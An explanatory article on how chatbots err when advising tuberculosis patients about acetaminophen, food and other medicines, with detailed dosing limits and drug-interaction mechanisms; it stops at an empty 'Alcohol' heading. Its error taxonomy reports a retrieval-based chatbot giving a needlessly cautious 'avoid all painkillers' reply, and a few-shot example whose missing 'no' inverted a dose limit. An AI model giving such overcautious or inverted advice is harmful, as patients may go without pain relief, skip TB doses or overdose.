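# Dangerous errors in chatbot medication advice: tuberculosis drugs, food, alcohol and acetaminophen

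## What patients on tuberculosis treatment ask, and how a chatbot produces an answer

Tuberculosis is a bacterial disease, usually of the lungs, that a long course of medicines can cure. In 2023, 10.8 million people fell ill with it and 1.25 million died, according to *User-Centered Refinement of a Digital Tool for Tuberculosis Treatment Support* (Iribarren, Aguilar Vidrio and colleagues, 2025). Treatment lasts months, and patients want to know whether a painkiller, a beer or a piece of cheese is safe with their tablets. Many people now ask health questions like these to a chatbot, a program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language. A patient who acts on a wrong answer may damage their liver or stop treatment.

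### The treatment, and why patients look for advice

The standard treatment combines four first-line tuberculosis drugs: isoniazid, rifampicin (rifampin in the US), pyrazinamide and ethambutol. *Treatment for Drug-Susceptible Tuberculosis Disease*, guidance for clinicians from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), divides the course into two phases. For the first two months, the patient takes all four drugs, which kill the actively growing bacteria and, in most patients, relieve the symptoms. The patient then takes only isoniazid and rifampicin for four more months to clear the remaining bacteria. Some patients need seven months of this second phase, such as those who have cavities in their lungs and whose sputum still grows the bacteria after the first phase. A newer four-month course that includes two other drugs, rifapentine and moxifloxacin, suits some people aged 12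 and over. These courses are for drug-susceptible tuberculosis, in which the usual drugs still kill the bacteria.

Patients tend to feel better long before the infection has gone. If treatment ends too soon, the surviving bacteria can bring the disease back. Missed doses also make drug resistance more likely, especially when the patient takes some of the drugs and leaves out others. Iribarren and colleagues report that missing a tenth or more of the doses is associated with about six times the risk of a poor outcome, including resistance and death. A daily six-month course has 182 doses, so a tenth is about 18, or less than three weeks of tablets in total. A course may therefore leave little room for missed doses. However, some patients probably miss doses because they are already doing badly, so the association does not give the risk that 18 missed doses add for any one person.

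Side effects make it hard to continue treatment and to know when to worry. Rifampicin turns urine, sweat and tears orange, which is harmless, but dark urine can be a sign of hepatotoxicity (liver injury from a drug or other substance). Nausea is harder to interpret because CDC's advice for patients lists it twice. An upset stomach or nausea is among the minor effects, with which a patient can keep taking the medicine. Nausea and vomiting are also listed with liver injury among the serious effects, for which the patient should call the clinic immediately. In its stricter guidance for clinicians, CDC says patients should stop the drugs and seek care at once if they have unexplained nausea, loss of appetite, dark urine or yellowing skin. Someone who feels sick after the morning tablets cannot tell from the nausea alone which advice applies, and the next check-up may be weeks away, since CDC's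 minimum is one a month.

### What patients ask

A Korean study gives the broadest view of these questions. In *Public Perceptions and Barriers to Tuberculosis Treatment in Korea*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 44,174 questions mentioning tuberculosis that were posted between 2002 and 2024 on Naver Knowledge-iN, a public question-and-answer website. They sorted these using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind current chatbots, which are trained on text and produce answers by predicting what comes next. The models identified 10,044 questions about tuberculosis medicines and assigned each to one or more themes.

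Of the 10,044 questions, 5,717 (more than half) were about managing the medicines and the difficulties of taking them. One person who had skipped the previous day's tablets asked whether resistance would develop immediately. How well the medicines work came up in 1,980 questions, and interactions with other substances came up in 1,629, about one in six. An interaction is a change in a drug's effect or toxicity caused by another drug, food or alcohol. The paper's percentages are lower because their denominator is the total number of theme labels instead of the number of questions.

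Of the questions about managing the medicines, 3,037 described side effects. Liver injury was mentioned most often (348 times), followed by skin complaints (309) and vomiting (288). In Korea's national register of adverse drug reactions, however, nausea ranks first and raised liver enzymes second. Park and colleagues suggest that the online questions may reflect what people worry about more than what most often happens to them.

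These counts are approximate. On samples of 100 questions, the models matched the researchers' agreed judgement 91% of the time when identifying questions about medicines and 90% when assigning themes. The researchers matched one another 98% and 94% of the time on the same tasks. The sample also leaves out people who do not post online, and some of the questions are two decades old. Even allowing for these limitations, questions that make up one in six of the sample would not be rare.

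Only 919 of the study's 10,044 questions contained any of the 547 drug names on the researchers' list. Most people wrote something closer to "I was diagnosed with tuberculosis yesterday and received medication." Whoever answers, including a chatbot, has to guess which drugs the person is taking, or ask.

Patients in Argentina raised the same worries in private messages. *Enhancing tuberculosis treatment support* (Roberti, Carmiol-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) analysed the messages that 277 patients at four public hospitals exchanged with their treatment supporters through a phone app. A treatment supporter is someone who follows a patient through treatment and answers their messages; the six in this trial were lung physicians and social workers. Patients asked most often about managing symptoms and side effects, in 532 messages. An 18-year-old woman asked whether she could eat pizza, because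 her diet sheet was unclear. A woman who weighed 40 kg had accidentally taken two 300 mg isoniazid tablets and asked if that was dangerous.

A 44-year-old woman asked whether she could skip a day of medication, and whether anything would happen if she toasted with a glass of cider and still took her tablets. The question about skipping matters at least as much as the one about cider, because a reply that only forbade the cider might lead her to drink it anyway and skip the tablets.

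Staff cannot always answer in time. One supporter in the Argentine trial told patients to expect replies from Monday to Friday, 8 am to 2 pm. A man wrote on 16 December that he had run out of medicine and got a reply on 28 December. By then he had fetched more from the hospital himself, and he stopped using the app. *User needs and design opportunities for a conversational agent for tuberculosis treatment* (Baek, Choi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 patients at a hospital in Seoul, 30 of whom had had side effects. Of the information sources these patients named, 55% were doctors and 26% were the internet. In interviews, patients said that doctors were busy and that there was no counselling at weekends.

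Baek and colleagues ran that survey in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT. By June 2026, 22% of US adults used AI chatbots to get information about treatments, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). That figure covers all illnesses.

### From the question to the patient's decision

A language model receives other text along with the patient's message. Filienko, Nizar and colleagues (2025) designed a chatbot for Spanish-speaking tuberculosis patients in Argentina. Their paper, *Transforming Tuberculosis Care*, includes all of the text hidden from patients, so readers can follow step by step how the chatbot produces an answer.

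When a patient sends a question, software places it inside a prompt, the text given to the model, which also includes instructions the patient never sees. In one of the simplest versions that Filienko and colleagues tried, the instructions defined the model's role as a healthcare tool for a tuberculosis app and specified short, clear and empathetic replies. The model had only this prompt and its training to draw on.

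A longer version of the prompt added few-shot examples, which are sample questions and answers for the model to imitate. The researchers took them from earlier exchanges between patients and health workers, partly so that the replies would sound kind and Argentine. But a model can copy an example's content as well as its tone. One sample answer was missing a "no", which turned the daily limit for acetaminophen, the painkiller also called paracetamol and sold as Tylenol, into an instruction to exceed it.

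Other versions used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages from documents and gives them to the model with the question. The documents came from the CDC, the Mayo Clinic and other medical sources. Retrieval systems of this type convert the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then copy the passages whose lists are closest to the question's into the prompt.

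A passage can closely match a question and still be the wrong one to retrieve. Asked whether painkillers are safe with tuberculosis drugs, Filienko and colleagues' system retrieved a passage about other medicines, which included the line "All TB drugs can be toxic to the liver," and its reply was wrongly cautious. Trustworthy sources can also conflict. CDC tells patients that taking the medicine with food can help the body absorb it, but tells clinicians that the body absorbs every one of the drugs except rifapentine best on an empty stomach. If the software retrieves only one of these passages, the prompt contains no indication that the other exists.

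In the most elaborate version, a first model labelled each message as emotional or informational, and only the informational ones went to the model with medical documents. One example for this step, a patient who is worried because she is in a lot of pain, is labelled "emotional." A similar message about abdominal pain, which CDC lists as a serious side effect, could therefore go to the model that was instructed to comfort patients and had no medical documents.

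The model then writes its reply one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of all the text before it. In the design by Filienko and colleagues, a treatment supporter receives several draft replies and sends the patient the most suitable one.

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT has no such reviewer, so its reply goes straight to the person who asked. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges that ChatGPT can make mistakes and encourages people to verify important information. That leaves the checking to someone who asked because they did not know the answer. US users can now let ChatGPT read their medical records, which could supply the drug list that most questions leave out. However, OpenAI cautions that these records may still list a medicine the person has stopped taking.

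A chatbot built only for tuberculosis handles a narrower range of questions, and people who know the disease can check its answers before or after someone asks. Baek and colleagues built one inside KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app, with fixed menus and replies that tuberculosis specialists had reviewed in advance. It uses no language model, so it sends only approved text and cannot answer questions its designers did not foresee. The chatbot designed by Filienko and colleagues can respond to any question, but it relies on a supporter to read each draft properly. Their published evaluation offers little evidence on whether supporters would do this, because three clinical experts, who had time to study the replies, questioned the models.

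In the last step, the patient decides whether to take the painkiller and whether to take that night's tuberculosis tablets. An unsafe answer is one that could harm a patient who acted on it, so judging an answer means considering what she might do after reading it.

### Four kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is a false statement about a drug, a food or the disease. An example would be "Alcohol makes no difference to tuberculosis tablets." The CDC warns that drinking alcohol during treatment can be dangerous and may hurt the liver.

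A wrong number is a dose, limit, interval or length of treatment with the wrong value, unit or direction. For example, "You can stop after two months" gives the length of the first phase as if it were the whole course. Direction matters because writing "more than" instead of "less than" can do as much damage as misplacing a decimal point.

An omission is a missing warning, question or instruction that makes an otherwise correct answer dangerous. Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because a reviewer can't find them by checking each sentence for errors. For example, the reply "Nausea is common with these drugs, so keep taking them" is fine for many patients, but it includes no question about dark urine or yellow eyes, and it is the wrong advice for a patient whose liver is failing.

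Needless caution keeps a patient from useful medicine or from treatment, as in "Do not take any painkiller while you are on tuberculosis drugs." The reply about painkillers that Filienko and colleagues describe was this type of error. A patient with a bad headache who believes such an answer may put up with the pain for no reason, or may skip the tuberculosis tablets to take a painkiller. Someone with liver disease may well need the stricter advice, so a chatbot that has no information about the patient's drugs or liver has to ask before it can determine whether the caution is needed.

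## How much acetaminophen is safe, and what lowers the limit

Most adults on tuberculosis treatment can take acetaminophen, but their limit is lower than the general maximum of 4 g in 24 hours. HSE's *Paracetamol dosing for adult patients under 50 kg*, guidance from Ireland's public health service, lowers the limit to 3 g for anyone taking isoniazid or rifampicin, and sets it lower still for people who weigh under 50 kg or have advanced liver disease. Patients on the standard six-month course take both drugs throughout. By the Irish guidance, a chatbot that gives these patients the general maximum overstates their limit by a third, although the same answer would be right for most people who ask.

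### How the body clears acetaminophen

The liver clears most of a dose of acetaminophen by two harmless routes. In glucuronidation, enzymes attach glucuronic acid, a molecule derived from sugar, to the drug. In sulfation, they attach sulfate. Both products dissolve readily in water, and the kidneys remove them in urine.

*Prescribing weight-adjusted oral paracetamol in adults* (Shah, 2022), a position statement from the British Hepatology Pharmacy Group, describes how cytochrome P450 enzymes, which break down many drugs, turn the small fraction that remains into NAPQI, a toxic by-product. CYP2E1 is the most important of these enzymes here. At ordinary doses NAPQI does little harm, because glutathione, a protective substance in liver cells, binds to it and neutralises it, and the result leaves in the urine.

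In an overdose, glucuronidation and sulfation reach their maximum rate, so the liver converts a larger share of the drug to NAPQI. NAPQI then uses up glutathione faster than the liver can replace it. Once the glutathione runs out, NAPQI accumulates and damages the liver. Because the liver keeps making glutathione, the same total dose is safer spread over a day than swallowed at once.

A person's limit therefore depends on how much NAPQI the liver makes and how much glutathione is available to neutralise it. Poor nutrition and long-term heavy drinking reduce glutathione. Isoniazid raises or lowers the amount of NAPQI, depending on when the patient last took it.

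### The adult limits, and why official figures differ

An adult dose is 325 to 1,000 mg every four to six hours, according to Public Citizen, a US consumer organisation. *Acetaminophen*, consumer guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives a daily maximum of 4,000 mg (4 g) for everyone aged 12 and over.

A person can keep to the recommended dose and interval for acetaminophen and still exceed the daily maximum of 4 g. Two 500 mg tablets taken every six hours add up to 4 g a day, exactly the maximum. Taken every four hours round the clock, they add up to 6 g, 50% more than the maximum. An answer that gives the dose and interval but leaves out the daily maximum makes a dangerous omission.

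The Tylenol Extra Strength label sets a lower limit of six 500 mg caplets (3,000 mg) in 24 hours, unless a doctor directs otherwise. The directions are two caplets every six hours, so someone who follows the interval but overlooks the limit would take eight caplets (4,000 mg) a day. The liver warning on the same label gives a different daily figure, 4,000 mg, as the amount above which severe damage may occur.

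FDA's *Organ-Specific Warnings* (2015) explains why some products have a daily limit below 4,000 mg. Some manufacturers choose a lower limit voluntarily. In other products, a second ingredient or the medicine's purpose limits the number of tablets. For example, a night-time product that combines acetaminophen with diphenhydramine, a sedating antihistamine, has a daily total far below 4,000 mg because people take it only to sleep. FDA was concerned that readers might think severe liver damage begins at the limit on a product's label, so it allowed manufacturers to print 4,000 mg in the warning instead. That figure comes from a rule FDA proposed in 1988 and still described as proposed in 2015.

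A chatbot could therefore defend a daily limit of either 3 g or 4 g for a healthy adult. The Tylenol limit matches the Irish limit for people on isoniazid or rifampicin, but the manufacturer applies it to all adults, for reasons unrelated to tuberculosis drugs.

British guidance differs for another reason: there is little evidence on body weight. *Unintentional paracetamol overdose in adult inpatients with low bodyweight*, a report by England's healthcare safety investigators (HSIB), compares the advice available to doctors. The British National Formulary, the standard prescribing reference, warns of a higher risk under 50 kg and leaves the tablet dose to the doctor's judgement, although it sets weight-based doses for intravenous acetaminophen. The UK medicines regulator considers low weight alone no reason to reduce the dose by mouth. Advice commissioned by the National Institute for Health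 and Care Excellence, which issues guidance for the health service in England, proposed specific lower doses in August 2020 but later dropped them.

The case behind that investigation shows why doctors still worry. An 83-year-old woman went into hospital after a fall, and a doctor prescribed 1 g of acetaminophen four times a day for her sore knee. She was eating very little. Staff recorded her weight as 40.5 kg on day 12 and 37 kg on day 25, but nobody reduced the prescription. She last received the full 4 g on day 20, then between 1 g and 3 g a day. On day 29 blood tests showed liver damage, and she died two days later. A coroner concluded that the prescription was too high and had contributed to her death. She also had pneumonia and sepsis, so her case can't show the effect of low weight alone. HSIB notes the same difficulty in published case reports, where the underweight patients often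 also had hepatitis, alcoholism or malnutrition.

Two sources limit adults who weigh 40 kg or less to 2 g of acetaminophen a day, but they disagree about the reason. NHS Frimley ICB's *Paracetamol… is 1g four times a day suitable for all adults* (2025), a safety message from a regional health body in England, calls low weight a significant risk factor. Shah finds too little evidence that low weight is an independent risk and suggests that it may be a sign of another illness that is.

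### Low weight, poor nutrition, alcohol and liver disease

The table gives the general adult limit, then the lower limits in the HSE guidance. Cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, is "compensated" while the liver still works and "decompensated" once the disease is advanced.

| Adult patient | Most in one dose | Most in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg or more, no risk factors | 1 g | 4 g |
| 50 kg or more, and taking isoniazid or rifampicin | 1 g | 3 g |
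| 50 kg or more, with chronic malnutrition, dehydration, alcohol use disorder or compensated cirrhosis | 1 g | 3 g |
| Under 50 kg | 15 mg per kg of body weight | 60 mg per kg, in four doses |
| Decompensated cirrhosis | 1 g | 2 g |

Tuberculosis often causes weight loss, so many patients need a dose limit calculated by weight. One woman who wrote to her treatment supporter in Argentina weighed 40 kg. Her maximum single dose would be 40 kg × 15 mg/kg = 600 mg, and her daily maximum 2.4 g. With 500 mg tablets, she could take one tablet up to four times a day, or 2 g. If she followed advice in a reply to take two tablets at once, she would take 1 g, two-thirds more than her maximum single dose.

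For a 45 kg patient, the guidelines differ mainly on the single dose. The Irish rule allows at most 675 mg at once and 2.7 g a day, while Shah allows up to 1 g three times a day. The daily totals are close, but Shah's maximum single dose is about 50% larger. The advice also differs above 50 kg. Shah considers 4 g a day safe for up to a week, even with risk factors, but also advises doctors to consider 3 g for such patients. For someone on tuberculosis drugs with a two-day headache, choosing the lower figure means taking one fewer dose a day.

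A patient with several risk factors is harder to advise. In the Irish table, a malnourished heavy drinker on isoniazid has the same 3 g limit as a well-nourished person on isoniazid who never drinks. The table also doesn't lower the limit further for someone on isoniazid who weighs under 50 kg. The glutathione mechanism suggests that the risks would add up, so a clinician may well choose a lower limit.

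HSE describes a 78-year-old nursing home resident who weighed 34 kg and had a respiratory infection, was vomiting and was not eating as usual. Her maximum was 500 mg per dose, but staff gave her four doses of 1 g in 24 hours. Her blood level of ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, rose from 26 units per litre the month before to 3,200. She recovered after doctors stopped the acetaminophen and gave her the antidote, N-acetylcysteine. Irish health services recorded 248 incidents involving acetaminophen in patients under 50 kg between 2021 and 2025, and only two of those patients needed treatment. Staff caught many of the errors before anyone took the drug, so these figures do not show the risk of taking too much.

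Heavy, regular drinking lowers the limit. US labels warn of severe liver damage in people who have three or more alcoholic drinks every day while using acetaminophen. Heavy drinking depletes glutathione. Alcohol also competes for the enzyme CYP2E1 while it is in the body and leaves more of the enzyme behind afterwards, so a heavy drinker may make the most NAPQI just after stopping. Neither the US warning nor the Irish table sets a lower limit for someone who has a single glass. The woman in Argentina who wanted to toast with cider would not have had to change her acetaminophen dose because of it, though whether the cider is safe with her tuberculosis tablets is a separate question.

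Liver disease rarely rules out acetaminophen entirely. Even in decompensated cirrhosis, the Irish limit is 2 g a day, and Shah suggests considering 3 g, based on case studies and expert agreement. A chatbot that tells everyone with liver disease to avoid the drug is stricter than either, though the FDA advises people with liver disease to ask a health professional before taking any.

### Children

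Children's doses are based on weight, at 10 to 15 mg per kg every four to six hours, according to Public Citizen. The daily maximum is 75 mg per kg, and never more than 4,000 mg, according to GoodRx's *Are You Taking Too Much Tylenol Without Knowing It* (2026). US labels for children under 12 allow at most five doses in 24 hours, which at 15 mg per kg also comes to 75 mg per kg. A 20 kg child can therefore have 200 to 300 mg at a time and up to 1,500 mg a day. As with adults, dosing every four hours round the clock goes over the limit, because it makes six doses.

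Adult directions apply from age 12, so the family of a thin child may give too much. By weight, a 12-year-old of 35 kg should have no more than 525 mg at once and 2,625 mg in a day, but the adult directions for Tylenol Extra Strength allow 1,000 mg at once and 3,000 mg in a day. The Irish limit for people on isoniazid applies only to adults, so a child on tuberculosis treatment needs a limit from the clinic.

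### What isoniazid and rifampicin do to acetaminophen

Isoniazid has two opposing effects on CYP2E1. While isoniazid is in the body, it blocks the enzyme, and the liver makes less NAPQI. It probably also protects the enzyme from being broken down, so the blocked enzyme builds up. Once the isoniazid is gone, the extra enzyme becomes active, and for a short time the liver makes more NAPQI than it did before treatment.

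*Inhibition and induction of cytochrome P4502E1-catalyzed oxidation by isoniazid in humans* (Zand, Nelson and colleagues, 1993) measured both effects in 10 volunteers. The volunteers took 300 mg of isoniazid daily for seven days, and single 500 mg doses of acetaminophen before, during and after that week. The researchers estimated how much NAPQI each person made by measuring its breakdown products in urine. These products fell by 63% during isoniazid treatment, rose to 56% above the original level one day after treatment stopped, and returned to the original level by the third day.

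A patient who takes isoniazid every day may therefore make less NAPQI from each acetaminophen tablet than before treatment. The risk would be greatest in the day or two after a missed dose or after the end of the course. If NAPQI rises in proportion to the dose, 4 g of acetaminophen taken at the peak would produce as much NAPQI as about 6.2 g normally would. A worried patient who skips a day's isoniazid in order to take acetaminophen could therefore take the painkiller just when the liver is making the most NAPQI.

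All 10 volunteers in the experiment were slow acetylators, people whose bodies break isoniazid down slowly. In people who break it down quickly, isoniazid levels might fall far enough between daily tablets for some of the rise to occur every day. The researchers also measured only breakdown products after one modest dose, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone's liver would be harmed.

The concern with rifampicin is that it raises the amount of many liver enzymes, and a review, *Mechanisms of isoniazid and rifampicin-induced liver injury*, lists CYP2E1 among them. But in *Contribution of CYP2E1 and CYP3A to acetaminophen reactive metabolite formation* (2000), a randomised crossover study, earlier doses of rifampicin had no effect on how much NAPQI volunteers made from acetaminophen. In a second group, disulfiram, which blocks CYP2E1, cut the rate of NAPQI formation by 74%. This makes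 it unlikely that the method missed a large effect of rifampicin, and it supports the view that CYP2E1 makes nearly all the NAPQI in living people. The study tested rifampicin without isoniazid, so it doesn't show what the two do together over six months.

Clinical guidance is still more cautious than this experiment. Shah counts long-term rifampicin as a risk factor, and BMJ Best Practice, a reference for clinicians, lists it among the drugs that may increase liver injury after an overdose. Both group it with other drugs that increase liver enzyme activity, such as carbamazepine and phenytoin.

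Case reports are the main evidence of actual harm. The US isoniazid label, reproduced by NDCList, mentions one patient on isoniazid who had severe acetaminophen toxicity. *Hepatotoxicity associated with acetaminophen usage in patients receiving multiple-drug therapy for tuberculosis* (Nolan, 1994) describes three young women taking isoniazid, rifampicin and other drugs. One had deliberately taken a large overdose of acetaminophen. Another had taken a combination product for a minor respiratory illness, and had abnormal liver tests but no symptoms. The third quickly became ill after taking acetaminophen for fever and malaise, which her doctors later attributed to the tuberculosis.

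These cases cannot establish whether isoniazid injured the women's livers directly or by making acetaminophen more toxic. Of the first-line drugs, isoniazid has the strongest association with liver injury, according to *Unraveling the Role of CYP2E1 in Antitubercular Drug–Induced Hepatotoxicity*, and the third woman had signs of isoniazid toxicity. All three women stopped their tuberculosis drugs until their livers recovered, then completed treatment without isoniazid, which would be the expected result in either case.

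The 3 g limit is a precaution based on a plausible mechanism and a few cases. It seems sensible, since it still allows three full doses a day. The evidence does not support telling people on tuberculosis drugs to avoid acetaminophen entirely.

### Hidden acetaminophen and repeated overdoses

A patient can stay within the limit on every packet and still take too much, because hundreds of prescription and non-prescription medicines contain acetaminophen. Two 500 mg tablets every six hours add up to 4 g a day. A cold remedy containing 650 mg, taken four times a day, adds 2.6 g. The total of 6.6 g is more than twice the 3 g daily limit for someone on isoniazid. The cold remedy alone would leave that patient only 400 mg a day from other medicines, less than one 500 mg tablet.

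Acetaminophen can be hard to spot. US prescription labels may shorten it to "APAP" or "Acetamin", and brand names such as Lemsip, Excedrin and Benylin Day and Night don't mention it. Since 2014, US rules have capped the acetaminophen in prescription medicines at 325 mg per tablet, but two 325 mg tablets taken four times a day still add 2.6 g, the same as the cold remedy.

The person taking 6.6 g a day would never swallow more than 1,650 mg at a time. In a single large overdose, NAPQI overwhelms glutathione within hours, and the person usually knows they have taken too much. With repeated excess doses, glutathione can run down over days while each dose looks normal. The early symptoms include nausea and stomach pain, which a patient on tuberculosis drugs could easily blame on those drugs.

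Chidiac, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, examined 24,092 hospital admissions in New South Wales between 2011 and 2020. Liver injury occurred in 6.1% of accidental poisonings and 1.5% of intentional ones. Accidental cases made up 17% of all admissions but 43% of those with liver injury. Part of this gap may come from who reaches hospital. People who overdose by accident may go only once they feel ill, and in this study they were also older, with a median age of 40 compared with 26. The 6.1% covers only people admitted to hospital, so it is not the risk from any one accidental overdose.

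Acetaminophen causes about half of all acute liver failure cases in the United States, according to *Acetaminophen Toxicity* (Whittaker and Cheema, 2025). Unintentional and chronic overdoses account for more than half of the acetaminophen cases in the US and the UK. Poison centres handled more than 80,000 cases involving the drug in 2021.

US poison centres recorded 220,160 liver injuries from all drugs and other foreign substances between 2000 and 2024, according to ReachMD, a medical news service. Thompson (2026), in *Tylenol, Other Medications Fuel Spike In Liver Damage Cases*, reports that the annual rate rose from about 11 to nearly 53 cases per million people over that period. Acetaminophen alone accounted for about 33% of the cases in men and 45% in women. Poison centres count only reported cases, so better reporting may explain some of the rise. The number of people exposed to acetaminophen,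 harmed or not, has been roughly steady since 2023, according to Maloney (2025), in *U.S. Poison Centers Report No National Increase in Acetaminophen Exposures*.

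## What food, alcohol and non-prescription medicines do to tuberculosis treatment

Patients on the first-line tuberculosis drugs can eat almost any ordinary meal and take most common non-prescription medicines if they get the timing and amount right. Alcohol and herbal remedies are the main exceptions. Official advice is often stricter. FDA's *Rifampin Capsules, USP*, the US label for rifampicin, includes the advice to take no other medicine without consulting a health professional, because rifampicin changes the blood levels of so many drugs. A chatbot that only repeated that advice would be little help to someone who has a headache and can't reach a health professional.

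### Meals and the absorption of the tablets

Food slows the emptying of the stomach and makes its contents less acidic, so some drugs reach the blood later and in smaller amounts. In *Impact of food on the pharmacokinetics of first-line anti-TB drugs*, Saktiawati, Sturkenboom and colleagues measured this effect in 20 patients starting treatment. On the first day, the patients received isoniazid, rifampicin and ethambutol through a vein, which puts the whole dose into the blood. They then swallowed the drugs on an empty stomach on one day and with food on another. The researchers compared the blood levels to calculate each drug's bioavailability, the share of a swallowed dose that reaches the bloodstream.

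Food lowered the bioavailability of isoniazid from 93% to 78% and that of rifampicin from 87% to 71%. Peak levels fell by 42% for isoniazid and 22% for rifampicin. Food had little effect on ethambutol and pyrazinamide. The US rifampicin label gives a larger loss, about 30%. CDC tells patients that food can help absorption, but this is wrong for isoniazid and rifampicin.

The standard advice is to take the tablets one hour before a meal or two hours after it. Saktiawati and colleagues worry most about patients whose drug levels are already low, since a further drop might weaken the treatment and let resistance develop. But their trial measured blood levels rather than cures, so it doesn't show how many patients would do worse if they took their tablets with food.

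A patient who feels sick taking the tablets on an empty stomach may miss the dose if not allowed to take it with food. In the trial, tablets taken with food still delivered more than four-fifths of the isoniazid and rifampicin that a fasting dose delivered. CDC's *Adverse Events During TB Treatment* lists taking the medicines with food among the ways to manage mild side effects. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its information on the combined isoniazid and rifampicin tablet, cautions that eating to settle the stomach may reduce absorption. Both are right, and a good answer would include both points, explaining that an empty stomach is best but a snack is better than missing the dose.

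Eating soon after the tablets, rather than with them, may avoid the problem. *Effect of interval between food intake and drug administration at fasting condition* compared Chinese patients who ate 30 minutes after their tablets with others who waited two hours, and found no significant difference in drug levels. With only 25 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, a queasy patient could reasonably try breakfast half an hour after the tablets before trying food with them. If the nausea continues, taking the tablets with a light snack is a better choice than taking them with a fatty meal, since *Nutritional Deficiencies and Management in Tuberculosis* includes fatty, high-protein and high-fibre diets among those that alter drug absorption.

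WHO's information allows a repeat dose for someone who vomits within an hour of taking the combined tablet. Someone who keeps vomiting needs to be seen at a clinic, because the cause may be liver injury.

### Aged cheese, cured meat and fish

Isoniazid weakly blocks two enzymes that break down substances in food. One is monoamine oxidase, which destroys tyramine in the gut wall and liver. Tyramine builds up in aged cheese, cured meat and some fermented foods. If the enzyme isn't working, more tyramine gets into the blood and makes nerve endings release noradrenaline, a chemical that narrows blood vessels. This raises blood pressure and may cause a pounding headache and palpitations.

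The other enzyme, diamine oxidase, breaks down histamine, which can build up in tuna, skipjack and similar fish. Histamine widens blood vessels, which may lower blood pressure. The US isoniazid label, reproduced by NDCList, lists headache, sweating, palpitations and flushing among the symptoms. A person without a blood pressure monitor would struggle to tell the two reactions apart.

Either reaction can also look like an allergy. Virginia Department of Health's *Isoniazid Side Effects when Taken with Tyramine-Containing Foods* (2024) notes that this confusion happens in rare cases. A patient who wrongly concludes that they are allergic to isoniazid may stop taking one of their most important drugs, when a food such as tuna set off the reaction. However, a first reaction with swelling of the face or difficulty breathing is an emergency whatever the cause.

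Sources differ on how much patients taking isoniazid should change their diet. The drug's label advises them to avoid foods containing tyramine or histamine. The US hospital system Saint Luke's tells patients to avoid only foods and drinks with "very high amounts", such as red wine and certain cheeses and fish. Virginia's health department allows small amounts of tyramine-containing foods, but its broad list includes yogurt, chocolate, coffee, tofu, raisins and sourdough bread. Neither the label nor the Virginia handout states how often reactions occur or what portion is safe.

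Saint Luke's advice fits the pharmacology best. *Characteristics of isoniazid-induced psychosis*, a review of case reports, describes isoniazid's effect on monoamine oxidase as marginal. Older antidepressants that strongly block this enzyme can cause a dangerous rise in blood pressure after a meal of aged cheese. Those drugs call for a strict diet, which a patient or a chatbot may mistakenly apply to isoniazid.

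An unnecessarily strict diet is risky for patients who have already lost weight. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk factors for drug-induced liver injury in tuberculosis patients*, pooled 41 studies of 34,251 people and found that malnourished patients had about 3.3 times the odds of liver injury from their treatment. Malnourished patients are often sicker in other ways, so poor diet may not account for the whole increase. Even so, it would be a mistake to take yogurt, tofu and dried fruit away from a thin patient to prevent a rare reaction.

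Patients don't need to worry about rice, pasta, bread, eggs, lentils, fresh meat, milk, fresh cheese or most fruit and vegetables, except for how close to their tablets they eat them. The young woman in Argentina who asked whether she could eat pizza could have been told that she could, well away from her tablets and with only a little pepperoni and Parmesan. She should avoid any food that has already given her flushing or a headache.

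Virginia's health department offers people who react to a food another option, which is to take isoniazid an hour before or two hours after eating it. Taking the drug an hour before is doubtful advice because, according to the US label, isoniazid peaks in the blood one to two hours after a dose, so the person would eat the food just as the drug level was highest. Avoiding the food is more reliable.

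The histamine risk from fish depends more on how it was stored than on how it is prepared. Bacteria make histamine when the fish gets too warm, and *Tilapia Consumption and Scombroid Poisoning* explains that cooking and freezing don't remove it afterwards. The fish may look and smell normal. It has to stay at or below 4°C from the moment it is caught, which a customer cannot check. Patients on isoniazid can lower the risk by limiting tuna, mackerel and bonito, and by refusing any that has been left in a warm place.

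### How the first-line drugs injure the liver

Advice on alcohol and over-the-counter medicines depends mostly on the liver. CDC lists isoniazid, pyrazinamide and rifampicin as causes of liver injury, but not ethambutol. *Management of drug-induced liver injury in people with HIV treated for tuberculosis* describes how each of the three harms the liver. Pyrazinamide, or something the body makes from it, seems to poison liver cells directly, and the damage increases with the dose. Isoniazid breaks down into toxic products, and in some patients the immune system also attacks the liver. Rifampicin can injure the liver in both ways, typically within six weeks of the first dose.

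Rifampicin also makes isoniazid more dangerous. It activates the pregnane X receptor, a protein that increases production of many drug-processing enzymes. *Clinical perspectives of isoniazid-induced liver injury* reports that rifampicin appears to promote the formation of isoniazid's toxic products through this receptor. Patients need both drugs despite that risk because they are the core of the treatment.

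Estimates of how often tuberculosis drugs injure the liver depend heavily on how injury is defined. Liver enzymes rise mildly in 10% to 20% of people on isoniazid and usually return to normal as treatment continues. *Alcohol Use and the Risk of Communicable Diseases* puts hepatitis from the first-line drugs at about 1% to 3%. Liu and colleagues cite estimates of 2.55% to 36.75% from studies with different definitions, patients and drug combinations. Age also matters. The warning in PrescriberPoint's *Isoniazid Prescribing Information* gives hepatitis rates of fewer than 1 per 1,000 people under 20 and 23 per 1,000 people between 50 and 64.

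Abbara, Chitty and colleagues (2017), in *Drug-induced liver injury from antituberculous treatment*, followed 1,529 patients at a London centre, of whom 105 (6.9%) had possible liver injury. About half of these cases began within two weeks of starting treatment and 88% within eight weeks, roughly the period in which patients take pyrazinamide. Five of the 105 died with liver injury as a likely contributing cause. Liver injury can also do harm by interrupting treatment. Sixty-three patients had to stop their drugs, and half of those who restarted took 28 days or more to return to full doses.

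### Alcohol

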